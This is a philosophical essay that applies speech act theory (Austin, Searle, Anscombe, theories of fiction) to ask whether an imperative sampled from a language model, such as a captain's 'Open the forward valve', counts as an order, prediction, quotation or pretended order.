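# Whether a command predicted by a language model is itself a command

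## What an order is and what a language model produces

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the first half of a letter, it produces the second half, and given a scene from a play, it produces the next speech. The text it produces is often an order, such as when a sergeant in the play tells a recruit to halt, or an assistant in a chat tells a user to restart the router. It is unclear whether anyone has given an order in these cases, because the usual account of orders starts from a person who speaks, and here it is hard to say who that would be. The question matters in practice because people act on what models produce, and software now carries out some of it before any person has read it.

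The usual account of orders comes from speech act theory, the branch of the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a kind of action. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin developed it in lectures during the 1950s, and his *How to Do Things with Words* appeared in 1962, after his death. His student John Searle turned it into a system from 1969 onwards. Austin's starting point was that a person who says "I promise to come" is making a promise rather than reporting one, and orders work in much the same way.

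### What makes words an order

Suppose an officer says "Leave the room!" to a cadet, and the cadet leaves. *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (Searle and Vanderveken 1985) gives terms for three things the officer did. She uttered three English words, which is the utterance act. In uttering them, she ordered the cadet to leave, which is the illocutionary act, the act a speaker performs in saying something. By ordering him, she got him to leave, which is a perlocutionary act, the act of having an effect on the hearer beyond being understood.

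These acts don't always occur together. If the cadet understands the officer but stays put, she has still ordered him to leave. The utterance act can also occur alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a sleeper who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower", which is grammatical but isn't a promise. A rough test for telling the illocutionary act from its effects is to put "I hereby" in front of the verb. Saying "I hereby order you to leave" gives the order, but saying "I hereby persuade you" doesn't persuade anyone. Searle and Vanderveken's explanation is that a convention can settle what an utterance counts as, but can't guarantee what the hearer then feels or does.

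Philosophers use the word *force* for what makes an utterance an order rather than a statement with the same content. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" both have the content that the person addressed will leave, but the first is ordinarily a prediction and the second an order. Grammar is an unreliable guide to force. "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a forecast, a command or a threat, and someone who overhears "shut the door" may have caught the end of "I intend to shut the door". An imperative sentence on a screen is therefore only some evidence of an order.

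Searle set out four conditions for a *directive*, the class of illocutionary acts that includes orders, requests and advice. Aziz (2025), in *Indirect Speech Acts*, reproduces them from a paper that Searle published in 1975:

- Propositional content: the speaker speaks of a future act of the hearer.
- Preparatory: the hearer is able to perform that act.
- Sincerity: the speaker wants the hearer to perform it.
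- Essential: the utterance counts as an attempt by the speaker to get the hearer to perform it.

Not every condition is necessary for an utterance to be an order. An officer who privately hopes that the cadet will stay has still given an order, though an insincere one. Searle explains in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* that whoever gives an order *expresses* a wish that the hearer do the thing, whether or not she has the wish. The essential condition is necessary, because an utterance that is not an attempt to get someone to do something is not a directive of any kind.

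Philosophers also disagree about how far the speaker's wishes belong in the definition. Kissine (2016), in *Non-Assertion Speech Acts*, discusses permission, which most languages express with the same imperative form. A father may let his son watch a film while strongly wishing that the boy would read a book. William Alston defines a directive by the obligation that the speaker tries to place on the hearer. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish define it by the speaker's intention that the hearer take the utterance as a reason to act. Kissine also defines it as a reason to act, but he thinks it is one because of how it bears on the background of the conversation, and the speaker's desires may not matter. A machine with no intentions cannot give a directive under Bach and Harnish's definition, but under Kissine's it would at least be worth looking at the conversation before deciding.

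According to Searle and Vanderveken, a request allows the hearer to refuse, whereas a person who gives an order invokes power or authority over the hearer and allows no refusal. Someone who gives advice claims no such power and, as Kissine notes, may not care much whether the hearer follows the advice.

The power need not come from an office. Searle's example is an armed robber, who can order his victims to raise their hands because he has a gun. (Searle and Vanderveken reserve the word "command" for cases of recognised authority, though most speakers use "order" and "command" interchangeably.) Rank still affects what the same words amount to. If a general asks a private to clean up the room, that is very likely an order, but if the private asks the general, it is a request or a suggestion. Some acts fail entirely if the speaker lacks the standing to perform them. For example, a passer-by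 cannot name a ship just by announcing a name for it. Austin calls this kind of failure a *misfire*.

Finally, orders and statements differ in what has to change when the words and the world don't match. Searle calls this *direction of fit* and takes his illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a list from his wife: beans, butter, bacon, bread. A detective follows him and writes down what he puts in the cart, and at the end the two lists are identical. Suppose the man actually picked up pork chops instead of bacon. The detective can correct his record by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops", but the shopper can't correct his mistake by changing his list. The shopping list has *world-to-word* fit because the man's job is to make the world match the words, and orders have the same direction of fit. The detective's record has *word-to-world* fit,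 as do statements and predictions.

Kissine adds that a person complies with a request only if the request is part of the reason he does what was asked. If a man's in-laws drag him to the sink and force him to wash the dishes, he has hardly complied with a request to wash them, even though the dishes end up clean.

### How a model produces a line

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a conditional probability distribution:

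P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ … wₙ is the text so far, and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next. It is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of human writing, adjusting it to reduce its errors in predicting the next token. In a loop called *sampling*, a program generates text by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the end of the text, and running the model again on the longer text.

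Suppose a language model is continuing a ship's log at a point where the captain is about to speak, and it gives "Open" a probability of 0.3. Once "Open" is in the text, the model gives "the" 0.9, then "forward" 0.2, then "valve" 0.5. The probability of the whole phrase is the product, 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.027, or a little under 3 per cent. A second run from the same log could easily produce something else, such as an order to shut the valve or a request for coffee. The 0.027 measures how likely the captain's words are, given the log, not how likely anyone is to open a valve.

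A conversation with a model uses the same loop, plus labels. In the set-up that Shanahan and colleagues describe, the text starts with a preamble and a sample dialogue laid out like a play script. A cue such as "BOT:" marks where the model's part begins. Software inserts what the user types, lets the model continue, and removes the cues before the user sees the result. Current chat systems use special markers for three kinds of turn. The *system* turn holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service, the *user* turn holds what the person types, and the *assistant* turn holds the model's output. The software around the model, often called the *harness*, adds these markers and normally stops sampling when the model produces the one that ends the assistant's turn. The markers are tokens too, so if sampling continues past that point, the model can also produce the user's turn.

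A model that has had only the first round of training is a *base model*, and it will continue a sermon or a ransom note. Developers then put it through *post-training*. One common form is reinforcement learning, in which people or another model judge sample outputs and the developer adjusts the network to make the favoured kinds of output more probable. Together with careful instructions in the prompt, this gives the model a steady default character, or *persona*, which is typically friendly, helpful and polite. The sampling loop is unchanged, but the probabilities no longer simply track what a human writer would have put next. Shanahan and colleagues concentrated on the base model, but nearly all the assistants that the public uses have been through post-training, so a conclusion about base models does not automatically hold for those assistants.

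Shanahan and colleagues also distinguish the *simulator* from the *characters* it generates. The simulator is the base model together with the sampling procedure and a suitable interface. A character (they write "simulacrum") is a speaker in the text, such as the captain in the log or the polite assistant in the chat. They hold that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, while a character can appear to have all of these. This is a philosophical claim that the engineering alone does not establish.

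### The captain and the valve

Suppose someone gives a model the opening of a ship's log in which pressure in the forward tank is climbing, the mate is waiting, and the captain speaks. The model continues with "Open the forward valve." Did anyone give an order, and if so, who? The same line can reach very different receivers.

In setting A, a reader of sea stories sees the line on her screen. Within the story, the captain plainly gives an order to the mate, who is standing next to the valve. The reader receives no order. She has no valve, and the line is not about any future act of hers, so Searle's first two conditions fail for her. This still leaves open what the model did in producing the words.

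In setting B, the reader is an engineer on a real ship. She has typed in the state of her tanks as a log, asked what to do, and received the captain's line as the reply. If she takes the line as addressed to her, the first two conditions hold, because it concerns something she might do next and is able to do. The other two require a speaker who wants the valve open and is trying to get her to open it. The captain cannot be that speaker because he does not exist. Whether the model can want or try is the question in dispute, and the company that trained it knows nothing about her tank. Even if there were a speaker, "order" might be too strong a word. In an example from Kissine, a traveller asks the way to the station and gets the answer "Take the B train", an imperative sentence used to give advice. The engineer's case looks similar, since the captain's authority over his mate does not extend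 to her.

In setting C, no person reads the line. A program picks it out of the output and passes it to a valve controller, which opens the valve. (Many current systems do something similar through *tool calls*, pieces of output that the harness runs as instructions to other software.) The words have caused the world to match them, which is what Kissine requires for compliance. But the controller understands nothing and has no option of refusing that anyone could take away. It would also have opened the valve if someone had typed the same line by accident. Engineers call such signals commands, but their usage does not show that an illocutionary act has taken place. If someone did give an order in setting C, the person who connected the program to the valve is at least as good a candidate as the captain or the model.

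Philosophical accounts of speech and of language models suggest four answers. The first is that the model only predicts an order, so its output is closer to the detective's record than to the shopper's list. The second is that the output is a pretended order, as in Searle's account of fiction, where an author really produces the words but only pretends to perform the speech act. The third, more sceptical answer is that no one is there to give an order or pretend to give one. The fourth is that the line becomes an order when someone or something takes it as one and acts on it.

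## First view: the output only predicts an order

The first view starts from the fact that developers train a language model to predict human writing. On this view, the captain's "Open the forward valve" is only a prediction of what a captain would say at that point in such a log. Likewise, a historian who writes that an admiral ordered his fleet to sea is not giving an order, and neither is a forecaster who predicts that a president will order a withdrawal.

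The behaviour of base models fits this view well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, describes a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and produces two more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually come in batches. Similarly, a base model that is given an order may well continue with another order. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default persona, likewise explains that models can play characters because they can predict what each character might say. If that is all that happens when the captain speaks, the model has only reported an order without giving one.

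The argument is sound for the probabilities that the model computes. It is much weaker for the line that the program draws from them.

### The forecast and the draw

In a simplified example, a model is given a ship's log that stops just after the quotation mark that opens the captain's speech. The model gives "Open" a probability of 0.60 as the next word, "Close" 0.30 and "Wait" 0.10.

In training, the log is a real text with a real next word. The training program computes a *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually comes next, and averages it over the text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) sets out the standard formula, which amounts to:

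loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text. If the next word in the log is "Open", the loss at this point is −ln 0.60 = 0.51, and if it is "Close", the loss is −ln 0.30 = 1.20. The program then adjusts the network to make the word in the log a little more probable next time.

Suppose captains in logs like this one actually say "Open" six times in ten, "Close" three times and "Wait" once. The model's average loss is then 0.90, the lowest that any set of probabilities can achieve. A model that gave "Open" 0.90 and the other two words 0.05 each would average 1.26. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards the actual frequencies. When the two differ, training changes the probabilities, not the logs, so the probabilities have word-to-world fit, as the detective's record does.

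Now someone runs the model on a new log, and the program draws "Close". This log has no next word yet, so there is nothing to check "Close" against. Nor was it the model's best guess, since "Open" had twice the probability. Ten runs would produce roughly six "Open", three "Close" and one "Wait". As forecasts of what one captain says at one moment, these contradict each other, but it would be odd to conclude that the model made at least four mistakes. Similarly, if a weather forecaster announces a 60 per cent chance of rain, then rolls a ten-sided die and says "dry" because it came up eight, her forecast is still the 60 per cent chance of rain.

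*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that people use the phrase "next-token prediction" for two processes that they should keep apart. In training, the model works from the real text at every step, while at run time it works from its own earlier output. The paper makes this argument about whether models can plan, but the distinction matters here too, because only in training is there a real next word to check the prediction against.

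A defender could say that "Close" predicts how the log would have continued if somebody had written more of it. It is hard to see what would make this true or false, since the user may have invented half a page and stopped, with no captain in mind. The defender could instead say that "Close" predicts what captains say in similar logs, but that prediction is in the model's probabilities, and a single word sampled from them doesn't show what they are.

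A sample can acquire word-to-world fit through use. Suppose an archivist covers the last line of a real log, has the model produce a line, and then uncovers the original. "Close" is now a guess that she can mark right or wrong. The word and the way the model produced it are the same as before, so the difference lies in how she uses it. A sampled line therefore seems to have no direction of fit until someone uses it. This counts against the first view, which treated the output itself as a kind of record. It doesn't show that the output is an order, because an utterance can lack both directions of fit, as an apology does in Searle's scheme.

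### Predictions that serve as orders

The captain's line could be a prediction and still be an order. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) describes a doctor who says to a patient, in front of a nurse, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." With this sentence, the doctor informs the patient, expresses a decision, and orders the nurse to take him. Anscombe therefore defines a prediction as, roughly, something that people can later call true or false after changing only the tense of the verb. This definition includes orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future.

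If the future tense has all these uses, something else must make the doctor's sentence an order. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* looks at how the speaker would justify the sentence. An estimate of the future is justified by evidence that something will happen, and an order by reasons for making it happen. The doctor may know nothing about this nurse's habits, but he has decided that the patient should have surgery, he has authority over the nurse, and she can hear him. If the man in the next bed says the same words because he has watched the nurse collect three patients at this hour, he is making an estimate. If she doesn't come, his estimate was wrong, but if she ignores the doctor, she has failed to carry out an order.

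An officer's "You will report at noon" works like the doctor's sentence. A cadet who replies "How do you know?" has misunderstood, or is being insolent. "Why?" is a better question, and the officer might answer that the inspection starts at a quarter past. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, Anscombe used the question "Why?" to test statements about one's own future actions. If the question applies, the speaker is expressing an intention and not merely predicting. The test also works reasonably well for the officer's sentence about the cadet. A clerk who reads the same sentence off the duty roster, however, can answer "How do you know?" by pointing at the roster.

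The officer's sentence is about the cadet reporting. The model's prediction, so far as there is one, is about the captain's words, because it predicts that "Open the forward valve" comes next in the log. To serve as an order, rather than only predict one, it would have to be about the valve and addressed to someone who could open it.

The model's probability of 0.60 for "Open" also passes the test for an estimate, because one can answer "How do you know?" by pointing out that captains in such logs usually say "Open". Neither question has a useful answer for the sampled "Close". The model produced "Close" rather than "Open" because of where a random number fell, which is neither evidence about captains nor a reason for closing a valve.

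### Predictions that bring about what they predict

A newspaper predicts that a bank will fail by Friday. Depositors read this and withdraw their money, and the bank fails on Thursday. The prediction helped cause the failure, but the newspaper didn't order anyone to withdraw money. The depositors acted because they believed the bank would fail, and they would have done the same if they had heard it from anyone else they believed. Even if the newspaper's owner had printed the story to cause a run, that would have been manipulation rather than an order.

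When a manager tells the evening shift, "Nobody will be leaving before six," his statement also makes itself true, but the staff stay because he said so and has the authority to. That is why it is an order, and it would still be one if they all walked out at five.

The engineer in setting B could be in the same position as the depositors. She might reason that the model has absorbed a great many logs, that captains know their valves, and that the line is therefore a decent guide to what works. If she then opens the valve, she is acting on evidence, and there is no need to suppose that anyone ordered her to. (It would be poor evidence if she ran the model only once, since the next run might say "Close". She would do better to look at the probabilities.)

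Sampling also makes a prediction come true in a more trivial way. Once the program has drawn "Close" and added it to the log, the next word in the log is "Close", so the draw can't be wrong, because it produces the event it would be predicting. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that nothing like this happens in the first round of training, where the model never encounters the consequences of its outputs and can't affect the text it is learning to predict. At run time, by contrast, "Close" makes a later sentence about a shut valve much more likely.

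The output thus affects the rest of the text and, in setting C, the valve. The first view is right that an effect on the world doesn't turn a prediction into an order, just as a branch that falls on a fire bell gets the crew out of bed without ordering them to get up.

### What post-training leaves of prediction

So far this section has discussed only base models. Shanahan and colleagues were unsure whether their account would still hold after reinforcement learning, and allowed that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down.

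Reinforcement learning gives the model's output a score, called a *reward*, instead of comparing it with a real next word. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward typically covers a whole utterance or turn, and that a penalty keeps the new model close to the base model.

The valve example shows what this does to the numbers. Suppose the raters think closing the valve is safer, so "Close" earns a reward of 1 and the other two words earn 0. Write p(w) for the base model's probability of a word, r(w) for its reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that strike the best balance between reward and penalty are:

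q(w) = p(w) × exp(r(w)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of "Close" by about 7.4. After rescaling, the model gives "Close" 0.76, "Open" 0.21 and "Wait" 0.03. Captains still say "Close" three times in ten, so the new probabilities predict their words less well, with an average loss of 1.37 instead of 0.90.

The defender can reply that the formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, with p(w) as the starting probability. On that reading, 0.76 is still a prediction of how likely a captain is to say "Close", given that he is the sort of captain the raters approve of. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the general idea "fine-tuning = conditioning" in *The Persona Selection Model* and think it is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

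Even where the mathematics works, the reply stretches the word "prediction", because nobody has a collection of logs by approved captains against which to check the 0.76. The number is 0.76 because the raters want the model to say "Close". That is a reason for making something happen, the kind of reason Anscombe associates with orders. But it is the raters' reason, and it concerns what a model should say in general, not what this engineer should do.

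Experiments also suggest that post-trained models are no longer simply predictors. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The post-trained versions were consistently worse at predicting text across nine collections, including news, scientific papers and even conversations with assistants. Further training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap. These models are old, so the size of the effect may be different today.

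A test by Marks and colleagues used a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and is easier to interpret. They gave it a message in the user's voice in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, a problem about dice for heads and a program for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The message broke off just after "it came up". The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. A good predictor should give heads and tails equal probability, and across fifty versions of the test the base model typically gave each about 50 per cent. So something other than the likelihood of the text was affecting the post-trained model's output. Marks and colleagues leave open what it was. One possibility is that the assistant's traits affect everything the network generates.

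A result in the same work favours the first view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat labels, it continued the line as if it were a field in a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. Whatever post-training adds seems to depend heavily on the chat format.

G. and Lindsey measured how certain models are of their next token using *entropy*, which is low when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. (In the valve example it falls from 0.90 to 0.65 after post-training.) For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Chat replies might be easier to predict, so G. and Lindsey also had five post-trained models read one another's answers to the same prompts. Each model's entropy was lower on its own answers than on any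 other model's. The base version of Llama did not have lower entropy on its own text.

They also gave the model open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", fifty times each. The post-trained model kept returning to the same few topics, while the base model's choices were more varied. When the researchers forced the answer to start on a different topic, the post-trained model's predictions of the next words became less certain. They infer that the model had selected a topic before producing its first word. If so, there may be a better explanation for its choice of food than random sampling.

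G. and Lindsey read their results as a shift from simulating a character to *enaction*, in which a model treats its outputs as actions that will shape its own future inputs. That is more than the first view allows. In OLMo-3, the preference for its own text first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which still uses the next-token loss, but on chosen conversations. So the first reward does not mark the point where models stop being predictors and become something else. G. and Lindsey used older models and simple prompts, and they don't know exactly what causes the effect. A model can also be very certain of its next word without trying to get an engineer to close a valve.

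These findings also apply more to the assistant than to the captain. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had the same Llama model write one-sentence news summaries in various personas, then asked it, in its default persona, whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to the pirate's. It also tended to identify its base model's summaries as its own, so its answers depended more on style than on any memory of writing them. Still, if post-training gives a model anything like its own voice, that voice is the assistant's. The first view is therefore more plausible for a sea captain's "Open the forward valve" than for an assistant's "Restart the router".

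### Quotation without quotation marks

The defender's best reply is to give up the claim that the sampled line is a forecast and say instead that it is a quotation without quotation marks. In full, the output would read: *a captain here might say, "Close the forward valve."* A witness who repeats a gangster's "Shoot him" in court doesn't order anyone to shoot. Unmarked quotation is also common. An interpreter at a meeting says "Sign here" without adding "he says", and everybody knows whose request it is.

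Reading the output as a quotation of what a captain might say answers the earlier objection about sampling. Such a quotation doesn't have to be the most likely thing he would say, so "Close" is as good an example as "Open". This reading also explains how the output can be in the imperative without being an order.

In setting A the reply works well. The reader of sea stories takes the line as the captain's, and supplying the missing quotation marks changes nothing for her. (A novelist may be pretending rather than quoting, which is the second view.)

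Setting B is harder, because a person can give advice by quoting someone else. If a man asks his friend whether to lend his brother money, and the friend replies, "As my grandmother said, never lend to family," the friend has quoted his grandmother and also given advice. The engineer asked what to do and received the line as her answer. Somebody can use a captain's words to advise her, though a defender of this view can fairly ask who is doing so here.

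The reply is weaker still for an ordinary assistant. When it produces "Restart the router", there is no captain to quote, so the defender has to say that the output means *a helpful assistant would say, "Restart the router."* But then everything the assistant produces would have the same unstated preface, and the user couldn't tell this assistant from one that simply advises her. A call centre worker who reads "Please restart your router" from a script is also saying words that someone else chose for a helpful employee, but she is still asking the customer to restart the router.

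In setting C, whether the reply is correct depends largely on where the line appears. If the model writes a story and a badly made program treats the captain's quoted words as an instruction, the reply describes the accident correctly. But many systems keep a separate place in the output for tool calls, and the harness runs only what appears there.

Research on such systems already treats the two kinds of output differently. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tests models in ALFWorld, a simulated household that a model controls through text. At 710 points in the simulation, the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the true next observation to a false one, and they scored its possible actions separately. Only the observations can be checked against a true answer from the simulator, which carries out whatever action the model chooses.

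If "close forward valve" appears in the place reserved for tool calls, the harness will run it, and no part of the system treats the words as a sample of how captains talk. A defender of this view who still calls the words a quotation would have to explain how a tool call that wasn't a quotation would differ.

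## Second view: the output is a pretended order

On the second view, a language model that outputs a command really produces the words but only pretends to give the order, much as a novelist does. A novelist who writes "'Open the forward valve,' said the captain" isn't ordering anyone to open a valve, and she isn't quoting anyone either, because there was no captain. This view draws on the account of fiction in Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975).

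### Searle's account of fiction

Searle compares a New York Times report from December 1972 with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*. In the report, a group of officials rejects an idea of President Nixon's about property taxes. In the novel, a young lieutenant potters in a garden outside Dublin in 1916 and looks forward to ten days without horses. Both writers use their words literally and describe what somebody did.

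The reporter is making an assertion, and Searle lists the rules that apply to her:

- She commits herself to the truth of what she writes.
- She must be able to give evidence or reasons for it.
- It must not already be obvious to her and her readers.
- She commits herself to believing it.

If she breaks one of these rules, her readers can complain that she was wrong, had no evidence, wasted their time or lied. None of these complaints applies to Murdoch. If no such lieutenant ever stood in a Dublin garden, she has made no mistake, and it would be silly to ask for her sources.

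Searle rejects the view that Murdoch is performing a different illocutionary act, that of telling a story. The meaning of a sentence normally determines what kind of act a speaker performs with it, which is why a speaker uses "John can run the mile" to make a statement and "Can John run the mile?" to ask a question. If the sentences in novels were used for some other act, they would need other meanings, and readers would have to learn English again to follow a novel.

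Searle himself answers that Murdoch pretends to make an assertion. Novelists pretend in the way that a man pretends to be Nixon in a game of charades, without trying to deceive anybody. He would be trying to deceive people if he pretended to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service.

People usually pretend to do something by really doing part of it. A child in a parked car pretends to drive by really turning the steering wheel. In the same way, Murdoch pretends to inform us about a lieutenant (the illocutionary act) by really writing an English sentence (the utterance act).

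Searle pictures the rules of assertion as vertical lines that connect words to the world. Fiction adds conventions, which he calls *horizontal*, that break these connections. They let a writer use words with their ordinary meanings but without taking on the usual commitments. Fiction differs from lying because the novelist invokes a convention that suspends the rules a liar breaks.

Since the novelist and the reporter perform the same kind of utterance act, nothing in the wording marks a text as fiction. Searle concludes that the author's intention must decide the matter. Nobody can pretend without intending to, so a text is fiction if its author wrote it with the intention of invoking the horizontal conventions. (Whether a language model can intend any such thing is the third view's main question.)

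### From assertions to orders

Searle says that fiction writers normally pretend to make statements, descriptions and the like, and he develops his account for those. *Determination and Uniformity* (Predelli 2017) gives the best argument for extending it to orders. Its example is "John can run the mile. Yet, can John run the mile?" This sounds wrong in conversation, because the speaker asks about something he has just claimed to know, and it sounds just as wrong in a novel. If novelists performed special acts, such as "storytelling" for statements and "fiction-wondering" for questions, it would be a coincidence that these clashed in the same way as ordinary statements and questions. Pretence easily explains the clash, because a pretended question counts as a question within the pretence.

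Orders follow the same pattern. A captain, real or fictional, would sound strange saying "Open the forward valve, that's an order, and leave it shut if you prefer." Predelli's example of an imperative is a line by Baudelaire that tells the reader to get drunk and stay drunk. A reader who only imagines herself drunk has misunderstood the line, because it urges her to get drunk and doesn't describe her as drunk.

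When a novelist writes an order for a character, the conventions of fiction suspend the usual conditions for a directive. A real captain who says "Open the forward valve" expresses a wish for the mate to open it, invokes his authority over the mate, needs the mate to be able to do it, and is trying to get him to do it. The novelist who writes that line expresses no such wish, may have no authority over any crew, and isn't trying to get anyone to open a valve.

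Someone who makes an assertion mainly commits himself, while someone who gives an order also demands something of the hearer. Searle's discussion leaves this difference aside. The conventions of fiction must therefore release the audience from obligation as well as the author from commitment. A ship's mate who reads the novel and leaves every valve shut has disobeyed nobody. Within the story, all the usual conditions for orders still apply. The mate can disobey, the captain can secretly hope that he will, and a cabin boy who says the same words has overstepped his rank.

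### A story, a stage and a script

The phrase "pretended order" is too broad, because the captain's line can appear in a novel, on a stage or in a script, and the author or performer does something different in each case.

When a novelist writes in the third person that a captain said "Open the forward valve", she pretends to assert that the captain said it, so she is pretending to report an order rather than give one. In a first-person story, the author also pretends to be the narrator. According to Searle, Arthur Conan Doyle pretends to be Dr Watson making assertions about Sherlock Holmes. If Watson reports that Holmes told him to bring a revolver, Conan Doyle is still only pretending to report an order. He would pretend to give one if he had Watson tell the reader to look at a map.

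The clearest case of a pretended order occurs on stage. The actor who plays the captain pretends to give the order by saying the words aloud, in a commanding voice, to a colleague who plays the mate. The colleague pretends to obey, perhaps by really turning a wheel that isn't connected to anything.

Searle thinks that most of a script isn't pretence. The playwright gives the actors serious directions about what to say and do, so writing a script is more like writing "a recipe for pretense", which has the same kind of force as a recipe for a cake. When she writes "Open the forward valve" next to the captain's name, she gives a real directive to the actor, not to the mate. The actor complies by saying the line, even if nobody opens a valve.

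In setting A, where the reader of sea stories sees the captain's line in a ship's log, the output is most like a passage in a novel. If anyone is pretending, they are pretending to report what the captain said. If the reader had instead typed "You are the captain and I am the mate" and the model had answered in character, the output would be closer to an actor's line. A chat program can also involve a script, in the form of a preamble that tells the model which part to play. Someone at the company wrote those directions in earnest, even if everything the model then produces in the part is pretence.

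Setting B mixes fiction with fact, because the engineer typed in the state of her own tanks. Searle's test for such mixtures is to ask what would count as a mistake. Murdoch isn't mistaken if her lieutenant never existed, but she can be mistaken about Dublin, because she refers to the real city. Similarly, Conan Doyle has blundered if Holmes walks from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route. If the captain's line mentions a valve that the engineer's ship doesn't have, she will say the output is wrong, whereas the reader in setting A has no reason to object. The engineer can therefore accept that the captain is invented and still take the valve to be a real one on her ship.

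In setting C, where a program passes the line to a valve controller, the tool call is more like the stage direction "He turns the wheel" than like anything the captain says, because stage directions are the part of a play that someone is really supposed to carry out. But an actor following a stage direction normally performs a harmless imitation, while the controller opens a working valve. A closer case would be a theatre that borrowed its wheel from the boiler room without disconnecting it, so that the hall fills with steam when the actor turns it as directed. The playwright gave a real direction, though without intending that result. If tool calls are like this, the second view is wrong about them, because a stage direction isn't a pretended order.

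The accident is of a different kind if the program has picked the captain's line out of a story. A stagehand who hears the line from the wings and runs off to open the theatre's water main has mistaken a pretended order for a real one. A program could do the same because, as Searle claims, nothing in the wording of a text marks it as fiction. If the program checks only for the words "open the forward valve", it will find them in both real and pretended orders.

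### Serious directives in fiction

A writer can also use fiction to say something in earnest. Searle takes the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to be a genuine assertion by Tolstoy that is part of the novel but not of the story. He adds that a work of fiction can convey a message that none of its sentences states, and admits that there is no general theory of how this happens.

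An author can convey a directive in the same way. A father whose son never saves any pocket money tells him a story in which a squirrel says to her young, "Bury half of what you find." The father is pretending to report the squirrel's order, but he is really advising his son, and the boy probably knows it. The captain's line could likewise be a pretended order that conveys a serious recommendation to the engineer in setting B. As with a quotation, though, someone has to be using it to advise her.

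One might object that an utterance is either pretended or serious, not both. Bergman and Franzén, in *The Force of Fictional Discourse*, think it almost true by definition that nobody can pretend to do something and actually do it in a single act. They discuss a possible counterexample from Andrea Sauchelli. Odysseus has come home disguised as a beggar, and his wife's suitors ask him to play Odysseus in a skit. Sauchelli thinks he both pretends to be Odysseus and is Odysseus. Bergman and Franzén reply that he is really pretending to be a beggar who is pretending to be Odysseus.

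Whether an order is pretended can depend on who the hearer is. Suppose the actor playing the captain sees a lamp coming loose above his colleague's head and shouts his next line, "Get below!", half a minute early. He pretends to order the mate below deck, and he really tells his colleague to move. He has performed one utterance act but two different illocutionary acts, one pretended and one real. So even if a model's output is a pretended order from a captain to his mate, it could still be real advice to an engineer.

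### Making fiction as a real act

Many philosophers now reject Searle's account because they think an author does something real when she makes up a story. Bergman and Franzén point out that people can pretend to assert things without creating fiction. During a sound check before a radio address, Ronald Reagan joked that he had outlawed Russia and that the bombing would begin in five minutes. Reagan was pretending to assert something at least as much as Tolkien was when writing that a hobbit lived in a hole in the ground, but he was telling a joke, not a story. An actress who plays Nora in *A Doll's House* also pretends, but Ibsen made up what happens to Nora.

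The example of the actor comes from the philosopher Gregory Currie, who proposed in 1985 that making fiction is an illocutionary act with its own kind of intention. On his definition, as Bergman and Franzén give it, an author performs this act if she intends suitable readers:

1. to make believe what she writes,
2. to recognise that she intends this, and
3. to treat that recognition as a reason for making believe.

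A suitable reader may be anyone who reads the text and knows English. If Currie is right, the novelist's sentence about the captain carries a real directive, roughly *imagine that the captain ordered the mate to open the valve*. The reader can comply just by imagining the order, and she need not imagine that the valve opens, since the mate may refuse.

Bergman and Franzén object that a father who reads *The Hobbit* to his children may have all of these intentions, although he is reciting the story and not inventing it. (A model that reproduces a page of a published novel from its training text would be in a similar position, if it had intentions.) They also imagine an author who is ashamed of her book and asks in the preface that nobody make believe any of it, but who has still written fiction.

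García-Carpintero, in *Predelli on Fictional Discourse*, agrees with Currie that fiction writers invite their audience to imagine things, but he defines the invitation by a norm instead of the writer's intentions. In the version that Bergman and Franzén quote, making fiction is correct if and only if its content is worth imagining for an audience with the relevant desires and dispositions. They reply that a dull novel would then be a faulty speech act, which seems too harsh.

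García-Carpintero accepts that authors often pretend, but he treats pretence as one means of inviting people to imagine something. Conan Doyle plays the part of Watson so that we will imagine Holmes's adventures. This also answers much of Predelli's argument, since questions and orders clash in the usual ways when an author pretends to perform ordinary acts. García-Carpintero adds that fiction doesn't fully match ordinary speech. When Huckleberry Finn reports that the Widow Douglas grumbled before supper, readers understand that she was saying grace, but ordinary speakers don't often undermine their own reports this way. A story also doesn't always need a narrator. Someone who casts shadows of a hawk killing a mole on a wall can invite us to imagine the scene directly.

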